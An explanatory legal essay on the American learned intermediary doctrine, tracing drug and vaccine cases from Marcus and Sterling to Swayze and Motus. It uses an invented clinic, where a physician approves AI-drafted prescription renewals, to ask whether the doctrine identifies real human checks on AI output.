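# Does the Learned Intermediary Doctrine Tell Us When Human Reviewers of AI Are Real Checks?

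## The doctrine and the argument from it to AI review

The learned intermediary doctrine is a rule of American product liability law. Manufacturers ordinarily have to warn the people who use their products about the dangers. A manufacturer of prescription drugs or medical devices, however, meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the physician who prescribes the product. The physician is the "learned intermediary", the expert between the manufacturer and the patient. American courts developed the rule for medicines from the late 1940s onwards. Lawyers, legislators and scholars now invoke it for artificial intelligence (AI), because a professional often reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect, much as a physician decides on a drug before the patient takes it. Whether the comparison holds depends on what courts expect of the intermediary and whether people who review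 AI do anything similar.

### The duty to warn

A product can be well designed and well made and still be legally defective if its maker fails to warn of a foreseeable risk. A person who sues on that ground brings a failure-to-warn claim and must prove that the maker owed a duty to warn, that it gave no warning or an inadequate one, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm amounts to an injury. To prove causation, the person must show both that the product caused the injury and that a better warning could have prevented it. Lawyers call the second requirement warnings causation.

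Some drugs injure some patients no matter how carefully the maker produces them. In a 1980 decision, reproduced in the legal database vLex, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit explained that such a drug is not defective if it comes with proper directions and adequate warnings. Disputes over these drugs are therefore often entirely about the warning.

The Arizona Supreme Court's decision in *Watts v. Medicis Pharmaceutical Corp* (2016) shows why it matters whom a drug maker must warn. Amanda Watts was a minor when she was prescribed Solodyn, an acne drug. She took it for twenty weeks in 2008 and for another twenty about two years later, and was then hospitalized with lupus and hepatitis, both of which she blamed on the drug. The maker's full prescribing information, which Watts apparently never received, linked long-term use of the active ingredient to a lupus-like syndrome. She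 did have a discount card, which stated that nobody had studied the drug's safety beyond twelve weeks, and a pharmacist's leaflet advising patients to see a doctor if they had not improved by then. A court would judge the card and the leaflet if the maker owed its warning to Watts, but the prescribing information if it owed the warning to her prescriber. The court adopted the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the warning goes to the prescriber, but it let the lawsuit continue because a maker that warns the prescriber inadequately is still liable to the patient.

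The choice of recipient also affects causation. In *Salinero v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), quoted in the law firm Reed Smith's state-by-state survey for defence lawyers, the Eleventh Circuit required the patient to show that her physician would not have used the device if the maker had given adequate warnings, regardless of what she herself would have done.

### Origin and acceptance

Arnold and Duncan (2014), in *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, trace the rule to *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals* (1948), in which a New York trial court ruled that the maker of a prescription suppository was not liable for failing to warn the patient's parents directly. The court accepted that the same complaint would have succeeded against a product on open sale, but it treated a prescription product differently because of what it expected of physicians. In a passage reprinted in FindLaw's *The Intersection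 of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, the court saw no reason to think that a physician would ignore his own knowledge of drugs and "substitute for his own judgment that of a drug manufacturer". It also did not expect a doctor who relied on the maker's information to prescribe without knowing that information. Both are assumptions about how physicians behave, and the court offered no evidence for either in that passage.

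Another New York judge soon qualified them. In *Wechsler v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1950, on the case-law site Cetient), the complaint alleged that a maker had concealed its drug's fatal properties from the medical profession. The judge cited *Marcus* for the point that a prescribing physician can be expected to exercise "surveillance" over a product, but let the negligence claim proceed. The judge reasoned that not every physician can know a new drug well or run laboratory tests on it, and that a physician may reasonably rely on the reports of a large and reputable manufacturer. On this view, the expert's scrutiny is real but limited and depends heavily on what the maker discloses.

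The doctrine's name came from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, which courts cite as a 1966 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. The full opinion, in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, shows that the manufacturer lost, which counts against the idea that the doctrine began as a way to protect industry. Maxine Cornish took the drug Aralen every day for about four years and suffered extensive, permanent damage to her sight. The manufacturer had added the risk to its product card in 1960, but the jury could have found that doctors did not regularly consult such cards. The manufacturer did not send a letter to all doctors until January 1963, after she had stopped taking the drug.

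The company argued that it owed no warning to the few people with a rare sensitivity, and it relied on cases about goods sold over the counter. A warning on those goods does little for buyers who don't know they are allergic. The court replied that a prescription drug is different because the purchaser's doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knows of the side effect and its symptoms can watch for them, which gives an "excellent chance" of avoiding injury, especially when the injury develops slowly. The phrase entered the law as part of this argument that a warning would have worked.

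In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes statements of American law, put the doctrine into section 6(d) of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A restatement has no force until a court adopts it, as Arizona's did in *Watts*. Under section 6(d), a prescription drug or device is not reasonably safe if reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks do not reach the right people, normally the prescriber and any other care provider who is "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following the warnings. The maker must warn the patient instead when it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position. The official commentary, as FindLaw quotes it, describes such providers as having a "much-diminished role as an evaluator or decision-maker", as in the mass vaccination programmes behind *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968)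 and *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974).

The doctrine is now almost universally accepted. Owens (2022), in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*, wrote for the Washington Supreme Court that every state has adopted it "in some iteration". Counts of firm adoptions are lower and depend on what qualifies as adoption. Arnold and Duncan counted 23 state highest courts in 2014, while a later Reed Smith tally lists 37 states where the highest court or a statute has adopted the rule. West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine outright in 2007, in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl*, but no other court followed it, and the state's legislature has since adopted the doctrine by statute. The rule has also spread beyond drugs. In 2024 the California Supreme Court applied it to a machine for electroconvulsive therapy.

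### The courts' reasons

Courts most often justify the doctrine by the physician's knowledge of both the drug and the patient. In the standard formulation, from *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Wisdom called the choice of a drug "an individual medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The case concerned a polio vaccine that a nurse gave at a county clinic with no physician present (LSU Law Center, *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*). According to FindLaw, a physician making such a judgment diagnoses the condition, knows which therapies might treat it, understands the risks and benefits of each, assesses the patient's overall state, and decides whether the patient is a suitable candidate before selecting a treatment.

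Courts also want to protect the relationship between physician and patient. A manufacturer can send only general information, which may contradict a physician's advice to a particular patient. In *Larkin v. Pfizer* (2004), quoted by Reed Smith, the Kentucky Supreme Court worried that a patient faced with scores of possible side effects might overreact and give up a needed treatment. Patients also have little choice but to rely on the physician, since they cannot lawfully get the drug without a prescription.

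The difficulty of reaching patients directly is now a much weaker reason for the doctrine. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court cited the $1.3 billion a year that drug companies were by then spending on advertising, and made an exception for products marketed directly to consumers. Other states have declined to adopt that exception. In *Dearinger*, Owens conceded that manufacturers are plainly able to communicate with consumers, but rested the rule on the narrower ground that physicians communicate risk better. Federal labelling rules call for 18 sections of safety information, which physicians understand but, on this account, most patients do not. A manufacturer also does not know the individual patient's history. One member of the court, Gordon McCloud, agreed with the result but called the claim about patients' understanding an unsupported assumption, noting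 that many health websites explain the same risks in plain language. That objection does not answer the point about the patient's history, because even a clearer leaflet cannot tell a reader how a drug will interact with a condition that its author does not know about.

Critics of the remaining ground argue that medicine has changed. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Girod, 2007) reports their basic complaint that courts designed the rule for a paternalistic style of care that no longer exists. The *Perez* court added that managed care leaves physicians far less time to discuss individual risks with patients. This objection is empirical. In *Dearinger*, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers cited two medical journal articles as evidence that advertising alters what physicians prescribe. Owens found the evidence equivocal but relied mainly on the law of medical practice, reasoning that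 statutes oblige physicians to prescribe only for legitimate medical purposes, so courts may presume that they exercise independent judgment. If a physician fails to do so, the remedies are malpractice suits and professional discipline. The court therefore did not need to find out how often physicians fail to exercise independent judgment.

### From prescriptions to AI

Four parties matter when a professional reviews an AI system's output. The developer is the company that makes the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it and sets the conditions of review, such as how much time the reviewer has and which records appear on screen. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects each output before it takes effect. The affected person bears the consequences and often never sees the system.

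In an invented example, a group of clinics buys an AI system from a software company to read patients' records and draft renewals of their repeat prescriptions. One of the group's physicians approves 120 of these drafts an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. No renewal reaches a pharmacy without the physician's approval. The software company is the developer, the clinic group is the deployer, the physician is the reviewer and the patient is the affected person.

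Formally, this arrangement is much like the one that courts approve. A licensed prescriber stands between the product and the patient, and has a legal duty to exercise independent judgment. Thirty seconds may be long enough for the tasks on FindLaw's list if the patient is stable and on a familiar dose, because most of the thinking took place years ago. It probably isn't long enough for a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last renewal, unless the relevant test result is already on the screen. The approval looks the same whether the physician is a real check, meaning a reviewer who finds and corrects enough AI errors to make the final decisions better than the AI's alone, or a nominal one, who has little or no effect on whether errors get through.

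It would be convenient if the case law could tell these situations apart. The argument that it can has four steps:

1. Courts let a warning to an expert suffice because the expert makes an informed individual judgment, weighing the product's risks and benefits for one particular person.
2. The conditions on which courts accept an expert are the conditions under which that judgment really happens.
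3. Reviewers of AI stand in the same position as prescribing physicians.
4. The same conditions therefore identify the reviewers who are real checks.

The case law supports the claim about individual judgment well, though courts also have other reasons for the doctrine. A court that mainly wants to keep manufacturers from interfering between physician and patient could apply the doctrine even when the physician judges badly.

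It is much less clear that the courts' conditions track what experts actually do. *Dearinger* suggests they don't, since a licence and a set of legal duties were enough there to support a presumption of judgment, and the physician in the renewals example has both. Section 6(d) is more promising because it focuses on whether providers are in a position to reduce the risk and what the maker knows about that, so a job title alone should not satisfy it. But an expert who is in a position to reduce a risk may still do nothing about it.

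The likeness between prescribers and reviewers is also open to doubt. A drug is the same in every box, its label describes risks that the maker has already identified, and the physician makes the decision about the patient. An AI-drafted renewal is itself a proposed decision about the patient, and it may be wrong in a way that no general warning describes. The *Marcus* court thought it implausible that a physician would substitute a manufacturer's judgment for his own, yet a physician who approves a draft unread does something very close to that. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output, or miss what it missed, without enough checking. The AI case also involves a clinic group, which decides how many drafts arrive each hour. A developer that warns the physician perfectly may therefore have no control over whether the physician has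 time to act on the warning.

Even if reviewers and prescribers were alike in every respect, case law could not establish that the courts' conditions identify real checks. That would take evidence that reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors than reviewers who do not, because a reviewer can think carefully about a draft and still get it wrong.

### Duty and detection

The doctrine answers only the legal question of who owes a warning to whom, not the factual question of whether the reviewer catches the errors. Butler Snow's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2021), written from the defence side, calls it "a definition of duty, nothing else", and the courts agree on this point. Owens wrote that the doctrine bears only on whom a manufacturer must warn, and the Arizona court likewise based it on duty rather than causation.

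*Sterling* shows how much the two answers can differ. The manufacturer argued that Cornish's doctors had negligently failed to keep up with the medical literature, but the court held this irrelevant. A manufacturer that does not make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors is liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done", and one that does is not liable.

Suppose a court applied that reasoning to the invented clinic. The developer has clearly warned the physician that its system sometimes renews a dose that a patient's kidneys can no longer handle. The physician approves such a draft within the 30 seconds, and the patient is hurt. The developer has met its duty to warn, the patient may have a malpractice claim against the physician, and the review has failed. Now suppose the developer gave no warning, but the physician happens to notice the dose and corrects it. The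 developer has breached its duty, but the review has worked and nobody has an injury to sue over. Only the first renewal would come before a judge. The lawsuit might reveal a good deal about that draft, but the court would have no particular reason to ask what happened to the other 119 that the physician approved in the same hour.

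## When courts find that no expert stood in between

Judges sometimes look at how an organisation handled all its patients. In a group of vaccine cases, injured patients argued that nobody had weighed the risks for them individually, so the manufacturer had no intermediary to warn. Courts agreed, and in doing so had to explain what an intermediary does. Later plaintiffs went further, arguing that although a physician had prescribed the product, the decision had really come from the patient or an advertisement. Most courts have rejected this argument.

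### The polio vaccine cases

In March 1963, Glynn Davis, who was 39, took a live-virus oral polio vaccine from Wyeth Laboratories at a public clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months before his vaccination, the US Surgeon General's advisers had estimated that the vaccine would cause less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly among adults, and had recommended that mass campaigns give this type only to children. In December 1962 they accepted it for adults again, but only "with the full recognition of its very small risk".

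None of this reached Davis. A medical society in Idaho ran the clinics, and a Wyeth salesman managed the campaign for it. Posters urged residents to "KO Polio". West Yellowstone had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine there. The salesman told the society about the risk, but neither told the pharmacist. Each 100-dose bottle came with a printed insert about the risk, but the pharmacist did not read it and Davis never saw it.

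In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*, Wyeth argued that it had warned its customer, the medical society, which then decided to go ahead. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Merrill (1968) accepted the usual rule for prescription drugs. This vaccine was a prescription drug in name, but the clinics gave it to "all comers" and no physician weighed the risks for each person. The society may well have judged the programme worth the risk to individuals, but in Merrill's view neither a manufacturer nor its immediate purchaser may make that choice for everybody. Wyeth therefore had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, either by giving them itself or by obliging the society to do so. Posters, spoken warnings or a form to read and sign would have been enough.

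Wyeth also said that any sensible person would have accepted a risk of less than one in a million. Merrill answered with the government's forecast that about 0.9 in a million people over 20 would catch polio naturally in 1962. Davis lived in an area with very little polio, so his risk was about the same with the vaccine as without it. On this reasoning, a manufacturer has to warn whenever the seriousness and likelihood of a risk, weighed against the benefit, call for a "true choice judgment, medical or personal". One judge, Hamlin, dissented because the society knew about the risk, ran the programme and had received the inserts.

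In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), eight-month-old Anita Reyes developed paralytic polio about two weeks after receiving the vaccine at a county clinic in Texas. The nurse who gave it had read the insert, but nurses there did not pass its warnings on to parents. Anita's mother had signed a form releasing the state from liability, but it contained no warning either.

Wyeth tried to distinguish *Davis* on four grounds. Anita's parents had asked for the vaccine, whereas Davis took it in a mass campaign. A nurse had given Anita the vaccine, whereas a pharmacist had given it to Davis. Wyeth had played no active part at the clinic, and it had not known how the clinic would give out the vaccine. Wisdom thought it made no difference who had given the vaccine or in what kind of programme, since in both cases nobody had weighed the risks for the individual. He conceded that the reasoning in *Davis*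 might not have applied if Wyeth had had no reason to know how clinics worked. But the law presumes that a drug manufacturer knows its own trade, and one of Wyeth's witnesses testified that the industry knew most people got this vaccine at mass sessions or county clinics. Those clinics worked in "assembly line" fashion, often without the time or staff for individual judgments.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and a conference of state epidemiologists warned the court that its ruling would endanger vaccination programmes. The epidemiologists argued that a warning was unnecessary because experts had already balanced the risks for the whole population. Judge Wisdom replied that such a calculation cannot replace a physician's judgment about one patient. Parents could also have chosen an older injected vaccine made from killed virus. For drugs with a small, unavoidable risk spread across the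 population, the court required either a complete warning that the recipient can understand or an individual medical judgment that the treatment is right for this patient. Anita's parents had received neither, and the court upheld the jury's award of $200,000.

However, a physician could have helped these patients only in a limited way. Nobody knew how to tell which adults the vaccine would harm, and Wisdom called the risk "foreseeable statistically, although unknowable individually". No physician could have predicted that the vaccine would harm Anita Reyes. A physician could have considered whether a small random risk was worth taking for her, or offered the other vaccine. Those decisions require judgment about an individual patient, but a reviewer of AI usually has a different job, which is to notice that a particular output is wrong.

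### The nurse who checked every record

The nurse in *Mazur v. Merck* came closer to doing a learned intermediary's job. In 1982, the Philadelphia schools were vaccinating children against measles, mumps and rubella under a city regulation. At Lisa Mazur's school, the children came to the gymnasium one class at a time. Edith Frederick, a registered nurse, checked each child's permission form against her health records and told a technician which vaccine to give. She also looked for signs of illness and sometimes asked children how they felt. Each child took three to four minutes on average to pass through the line. Lisa later developed a fatal brain disease that the manufacturer's insert linked to about one in a million doses of measles vaccine.

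The trial judge ruled that Frederick had acted as a learned intermediary because she had reviewed each child's record and made a considered decision. In the 1992 appeal decision, *Mazur v. Merck & Co*, Scirica disagreed for two reasons. Pennsylvania's courts would probably not accept nurses as learned intermediaries, because nurses lack a physician's training and cannot prescribe independently. Even if some nurses could qualify, the evidence did not show that Frederick did. She had never learned to weigh the risks and benefits of a vaccination, did not know that the vaccine might cause Lisa's disease, and could not remember reading the manufacturer's insert. She did not ask the children about medication, and could not recall whether she had turned anyone away because of how they looked.

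The trial judge thought a nurse could be a learned intermediary, but the appeal court rejected that view. Reed Smith wrongly cites the appeal decision in support of it. Scirica acknowledged that some federal courts applying other states' law have accepted nurses in that role.

The record check also seems to have failed in Lisa's case. Her mother had told the school that Lisa had been vaccinated against measles in 1973, refused consent to another dose and kept her at home for a week. She eventually sent Lisa back under pressure from school officials, but never returned the permission form. Frederick's records contain no signed form for Lisa, yet they show that she received the vaccine. The programme treated children without adequate proof of vaccination as unvaccinated. But according to the manufacturer's insert, there was no reason to routinely revaccinate a child first vaccinated at the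 age of one or older, and each decision to revaccinate called for an individual evaluation. If the mother's account is right, someone with the authority to look properly into individual cases could have caught this mistake.

Merck won anyway because of its contract with the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Merck had agreed to sell the vaccine only if the CDC took all appropriate steps to ensure either that a physician would make an individual judgment about each patient or that patients and parents would receive meaningful warnings in language they could understand. Wisdom had set out the same alternatives in *Reyes*. The CDC chose warnings, wrote an information sheet and required local health departments to distribute it.

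Scirica held that Merck had a duty to warn patients directly, because it could foresee that no physician would judge each case. But Pennsylvania law required only reasonable care, and Merck had met that standard by giving the CDC the facts, binding the agency to warn families, and reasonably relying on it to do so. Lisa's mother said she never received the sheet. The court assumed this was true and still decided for Merck, because Merck had no reason to foresee that she wouldn't receive it.

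### When the patient or an advertisement makes the choice

Unlike the patients in the vaccine cases, who dealt with no physician, Carole MacDonald had a gynaecologist, who prescribed her contraceptive pills in 1973 and renewed the prescription at yearly visits. In July 1976, eleven months after the last visit, she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The manufacturer, Ortho, would have won under the ordinary doctrine, because a jury found that it had adequately warned the gynaecologist, though not MacDonald.

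In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, the highest court of Massachusetts restored the jury's verdict (Abrams, 1985). Abrams reasoned that a healthy young woman usually chooses the pill over other contraceptives herself, which leaves the physician in a "relatively passive role". She then sees the physician once a year, collects a year's supply and has little chance to ask questions. Direct warnings were also feasible, since federal rules already required them for the pill. O'Connor dissented, objecting that the majority was assuming facts about physicians that nobody had proved, and argued that a doctor has to exercise professional judgment before prescribing any drug, whoever suggests it. O'Connor also found that every court but one had kept to the ordinary rule in earlier decisions on contraceptive pills.

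New Jersey's advertising exception came from a case about another contraceptive, Norplant, which consists of hormone capsules that a physician implants under the skin of the upper arm. Wyeth had advertised it on television and in women's magazines. According to the women who sued, the advertisements praised its convenience but did not mention that removal could be painful and leave scars. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, O'Hern (1999) thought that advertising changes the consultation, though he did not claim that it makes physicians prescribe whatever patients request. Patients arrive asking for a product, and physicians who are short of time or afraid of losing patients may give in. O'Hern imagined a diabetic patient who sees an advertisement and requests a drug that is dangerous for diabetics, and an "overburdened physician" who does not ask about diabetes. In his view, neither the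 physician nor the manufacturer should entirely escape responsibility in such a case.

The exception is narrower than it sounds. A manufacturer that follows the federal rules on drug advertising benefits from a presumption that its warnings were adequate, and O'Hern expected this presumption to settle almost every claim. O'Hern also admitted that Norplant was a poor test case because nobody can use it without a physician. In dissent, Pollock stressed that a surgical procedure requires a physician to evaluate the individual patient, and argued that the state legislature had already decided that the warning is owed to the physician. Earlier that year, in a case about the same device under Texas law, the Fifth Circuit had held that the doctrine applies as long as a physician-patient relationship exists.

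The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Centocor v. Hamilton*. Patricia Hamilton, who had Crohn's disease, discussed the options with her gastroenterologist, and together they chose the drug Remicade (LexPlug's *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton*). She later sued over a lupus-like syndrome. The drug's package insert had warned her doctors of the syndrome (midpage's *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton*), but a lower court focused on the company's marketing to Hamilton herself, including a video shown at a clinic, and adopted an advertising exception to the doctrine.

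The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton*, in an opinion by Green (2012). *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine* (Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham, 2012) reports that the court was unanimous. It held that the doctrine generally applies "within the context of a physician-patient relationship" (quoted in Gordon Rees, *Texas Adopts Learned Intermediary Doctrine*). Hamilton's claim then failed because she had not proved that a different warning to her doctors would have prevented the injury, as the company's trial lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon explain. *Direct to Consumer Advertising and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Mondaq) stresses that the court did not rule out exceptions in future cases.

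West Virginia's highest court went further than New Jersey's and rejected the doctrine outright in *Karl* (2007). Drug manufacturers there then owed patients the same duty to warn that other manufacturers owe their customers. The court cited drug advertising and changes in how patients and physicians deal with each other, and it saw no benefit in a rule that would need so many exceptions. The state's legislature reversed this by statute in 2016.

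These exceptions differ greatly in how widely courts accept them. The mass immunization exception is well established. Section 6(d) of the Restatement allows for it, and Oklahoma's highest court applied it in 1974, as Reed Smith notes. In 1985, a New York court extended the same reasoning to travel vaccines, which the manufacturer knew people usually received without an informed expert weighing the risks. The contraceptive and advertising exceptions are minority rules. *Texas Supreme Court Upholds Learned Intermediary Rule* (Hendrix, 2012), written for a business-oriented legal foundation, places Texas with the majority of states in refusing an advertising exception.

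### What the missing expert would have done

No court has set out a checklist, but the decisions suggest that individual judgment requires a qualified person who is present when the decision is made, considers the particular patient, and is free to refuse.

A qualified intermediary needs more than a health worker's licence, as Frederick's case shows. They also need training in the kind of judgment required and knowledge of the product. To be present, they must take part in the decision about the patient. The Idaho doctors who approved the polio campaign took no part in the decision about Davis. A calculation for the whole population, even an expert one, does not count as considering the patient.

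The freedom to refuse has uneven support in the case law. Courts readily ask whether a person has the authority to decide, and Frederick's lack of authority to prescribe counted against her. They are much less willing to ask whether a physician feels able to use that authority. Courts in Massachusetts and New Jersey considered passivity and pressure, but in Texas a physician who gives in to a patient would probably still count as an intermediary.

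The physician at the invented clinic group approves 120 AI-drafted prescription renewals an hour, one at a time. Suppose the group changes the screen so that the physician sees a list of 40 drafts and can approve them all with one click.

| Condition | Frederick at the school | Physician with 30 seconds per draft | Physician approving 40 drafts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | No, in the appeal court's view | Yes | Yes |
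| Present | Yes, but no physician was | Yes | Yes, for the list as a whole |
| Considers this patient | Checked the form, the record and the child's appearance | Plausible for a stable patient, doubtful if an important test result is not on the screen | Only if the physician opens the individual drafts |
| Free to refuse | Could hold a child back, but could not prescribe | Formally yes; in practice it depends on how long a refusal takes | Formally yes, but has to pick the draft out of the list |

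The court rejected Frederick as a learned intermediary because of what she did not know and did not ask. Time alone does not decide whether someone qualifies. A child was in Frederick's line six to eight times as long as a draft is in front of the physician, though part of that time was spent waiting and getting the injection.

The *MacDonald* exception does not fit the renewals neatly either. The clinic's patients may have even less contact with a physician than MacDonald had, but Abrams also relied on the patient's own choice of the pill and on federal rules that already required direct warnings. Patients who renew a blood pressure drug usually did not choose it that way.

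### Is batch approval a mass clinic?

Approving 40 drafts with one click seems similar to what happened at the vaccine clinics, because the real decision came earlier, when the clinic group concluded that the system's drafts were accurate enough overall. The Idaho medical society made the same kind of decision about its polio campaign, and the epidemiologists in *Reyes* defended one. Wisdom's answer to them applies here too, because a low error rate across all patients does not show that anyone has considered this particular patient. A physician who only scans the list for anything odd is doing something close to what Frederick did when she looked for runny noses.

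The developer may also know more than Wyeth did. Wisdom had to infer from general industry knowledge that Wyeth could foresee how clinics would use its vaccine. A company that supplies a button for approving 40 drafts at once can readily foresee that physicians will use it. If its software records how long each draft stays open, the company may also know how often physicians approve a batch without opening any of the drafts.

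However, each of the 40 patients formally has a licensed physician, whereas nobody with the authority to prescribe was responsible for Davis or Anita Reyes as an individual. The clinic's physician has that authority, owes each patient a duty of care and can be sued for malpractice over any renewal. Scirica gave the fact that the physician is "ultimately held accountable" as one reason to send warnings to physicians and not to nurses. The Texas court would also find the relationship it looks for, at least if the patients are the physician's own.

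Scirica considered how Frederick acted on the day as well as her job title, which gives a defender of the comparison a little support. But Scirica examined her conduct to confirm that a person without a physician's status fell short of being a learned intermediary, and did not hold that a physician loses physician status by working carelessly. In *Swayze v. McNeil Laboratories* (1987), the Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine even though the responsible doctors had left a drug decision to a nurse. Most courts would therefore probably treat the batch-approving physician as an intermediary and leave the patient to sue the physician.

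The objection is weaker when the reviewer has no such standing. Suppose an insurer asks a claims assistant with no medical training to approve AI-drafted refusals of treatment, 40 at a time. The assistant's name is on every refusal, but nobody qualified has considered any patient's case. This is much more like the vaccine clinics, although the doctrine was made for drugs and medical devices. Chatbots that advise patients directly don't have even a nominal reviewer.

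Batch approval may sometimes catch more errors than reviewing drafts one at a time. Suppose the clinic's system sorts an hour's 120 drafts and puts 100 stable patients in a list, which the physician scans and approves in ten minutes. That leaves 50 minutes for the other 20 drafts, or two and a half minutes each instead of 30 seconds. If most of the errors are among those 20, the physician may well catch more of them than before. Yet the rule in *Reyes* applies to each patient separately, and under it the 100 people in the list have received no individual judgment. The arrangement also depends on the sorting, and the system may list a patient as stable whose kidneys have started to fail.

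## An expert who could judge but did not

No physician saw Glynn Davis or Anita Reyes, so the courts did not have to ask how well a physician had judged. The question is harder when a qualified physician is present and has authority over the decision but leaves it to somebody else. If a court accepts as a learned intermediary a physician who could have judged but did not, that casts doubt on the claim that the courts' conditions track real judgment.

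### The operation in Hattiesburg

Reavley (1987), writing for a divided Fifth Circuit in *Swayze v. McNeil Laboratories, Inc.*, accepted such a physician. Michael Swayze was seven when he was accidentally shot in the knee in July 1978. A surgeon, Dr Attix, removed the bullet at Methodist Hospital in Hattiesburg, Mississippi. The anaesthetic, fentanyl, is about a hundred times as potent as morphine and depresses breathing more as the dose rises. A safe dose depends on the patient's age, weight and earlier doses, and Michael had already received 4.5 cc during a failed attempt at another hospital. Danny Collier, a nurse anaesthetist, gave him another 15 cc, a severe overdose. Michael's heart and breathing stopped about eight hours after surgery and again five days later. The second arrest caused permanent brain damage, and he died about three years later.

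Mississippi law allowed a nurse to administer fentanyl only under a physician's direction and supervision. Collier testified that he alone chose the dose. Attix was there throughout, but the two did not discuss the drug before or during the operation, and as far as Collier knew, Attix was unaware of what drug or dose Collier was giving. Other surgeons at the hospital worked the same way. Collier could not recall discussing the manufacturer's insert with any of them in his seven years there.

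Experts for both sides agreed that surgeons failed to supervise nurse anaesthetists adequately in the great majority of Mississippi operations. One anaesthesiologist, James Arens, answered "No one" when a lawyer asked him who was actually exercising independent medical judgment in hospitals like this one.

Michael's mother, Dicie Swayze, settled with the surgeon, the hospital and the nurse for a substantial sum. She then sued the manufacturer, McNeil Laboratories. She accepted that its warnings adequately described fentanyl's dangers, but argued that McNeil knew, or should have known, that surgeons were not supervising the drug's use, and that the company therefore had to do more than warn them.

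### Why the manufacturer owed nothing more

Swayze relied on *Reyes*, in which the same court had required direct warnings because no physician weighed the risks at the vaccine clinics. Reavley replied that Attix had "assumed the role of 'learned intermediary'" by being present at all times and taking responsibility for Michael's care. The dose was part of that responsibility, even if what happened was a "failure of decision".

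Reavley also doubted that warning patients would help. Swayze's lawyer had suggested posters or consent forms telling patients that doctors might not supervise their anaesthetic. Patients could do little with that information except press their doctors to supervise, and Reavley thought physicians "hardly need more incentive to be non-negligent".

The lawyers also suggested that McNeil could have reported the practice to the authorities, sent sales representatives to the surgeons, or sold fentanyl only to hospitals that enforced supervision. Reavley saw little use in visits and letters if the practice was as common as Swayze claimed, because the surgeons already knew about it. He conceded that McNeil could conceivably have pressed the hospitals or restricted its sales. But the law required only reasonable conduct, and he thought it unrealistic to expect a drug company to police individual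 operating rooms, where supervision varied with the surgeon's diligence and the hospital's resources. McNeil had no duty to control how physicians worked, "even if it is the prevailing practice". On that reasoning, clearer proof of what McNeil knew would probably not have saved the claim.

### The dissent

Goldberg, dissenting, would have let a jury decide. He thought surgeons who left anaesthesia entirely to nurses had no real relationship with their patients where anaesthesia was concerned, so Attix's physical presence did not distinguish the case from *Reyes*. He argued that an operating room could become "the legal equivalent of a flu clinic" if doctors treated it as one. McNeil's sales representatives discussed fentanyl only with anaesthesiologists and anaesthetists, which gave his view some support. Goldberg inferred that they went to the nurses because surgeons played no part in anaesthesia.

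His main argument concerned safeguards that a manufacturer knows are failing. In *Incollingo v. Ewing* (1971), Pennsylvania's highest court had held that a jury may find a warning insufficient if the supplier leaves it unchanged when it knows, or has reason to know, that people widely disregard it. A federal appeals court took the same position in 1975. A surgeon who has nothing to do with the anaesthetic cannot act on a warning about it, so McNeil was relying on what Goldberg called an "imaginary intermediary". He denied that his rule would turn drug companies into police. McNeil could have asked hospitals for assurances that qualified doctors would prescribe fentanyl, and stopped supplying any that did not give them.

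In Reavley's view, a physician becomes an intermediary by taking responsibility for the patient, and if the physician fails to carry out that responsibility, the fault is the physician's own. Goldberg would let a manufacturer rely on an intermediary only if it has reason to think that somebody is doing the intermediary's work.

Later courts have generally sided with Reavley. Bexis, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, collects dozens of decisions holding that manufacturers need not train physicians, supervise them or make sure they pass warnings on. In *Chao v. Smith & Nephew* (2013), a federal court in California refused to make a manufacturer second-guess a surgeon who had received its warning and chosen to operate anyway. Someone writing for defence lawyers has little reason to look hard for contrary rulings, but the list includes decisions from appeals courts in many states.

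### When the physician never read the warning

In *Swayze* everyone agreed that the warning was adequate. A patient who can show that a warning was inadequate must still prove warnings causation. Under the doctrine, this means proving that the physician would have learned of an adequate warning, would have acted differently because of it, and would thereby have spared the patient the injury. The claim fails if any of these steps is not proven, however poor the manufacturer's actual warning was.

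Victor Motus killed himself in November 1998 after his doctor prescribed the antidepressant Zoloft. His widow, Flora, argued that the drug had induced his suicide and that its maker, Pfizer, had failed to warn doctors of the risk. The doctor testified that he had neither read the label before prescribing Zoloft nor relied on information from Pfizer's sales representatives. Tallman (2004), in *Motus v. Pfizer Inc*, therefore ruled for Pfizer without deciding whether the warning was adequate. That question was "irrelevant", because the doctor would not have read a stronger warning either. According to Casebriefs' *Motus v. Pfizer Inc*, a study aid for law students, the trial judge had already refused to presume in the family's favour that a better warning would have made a difference.

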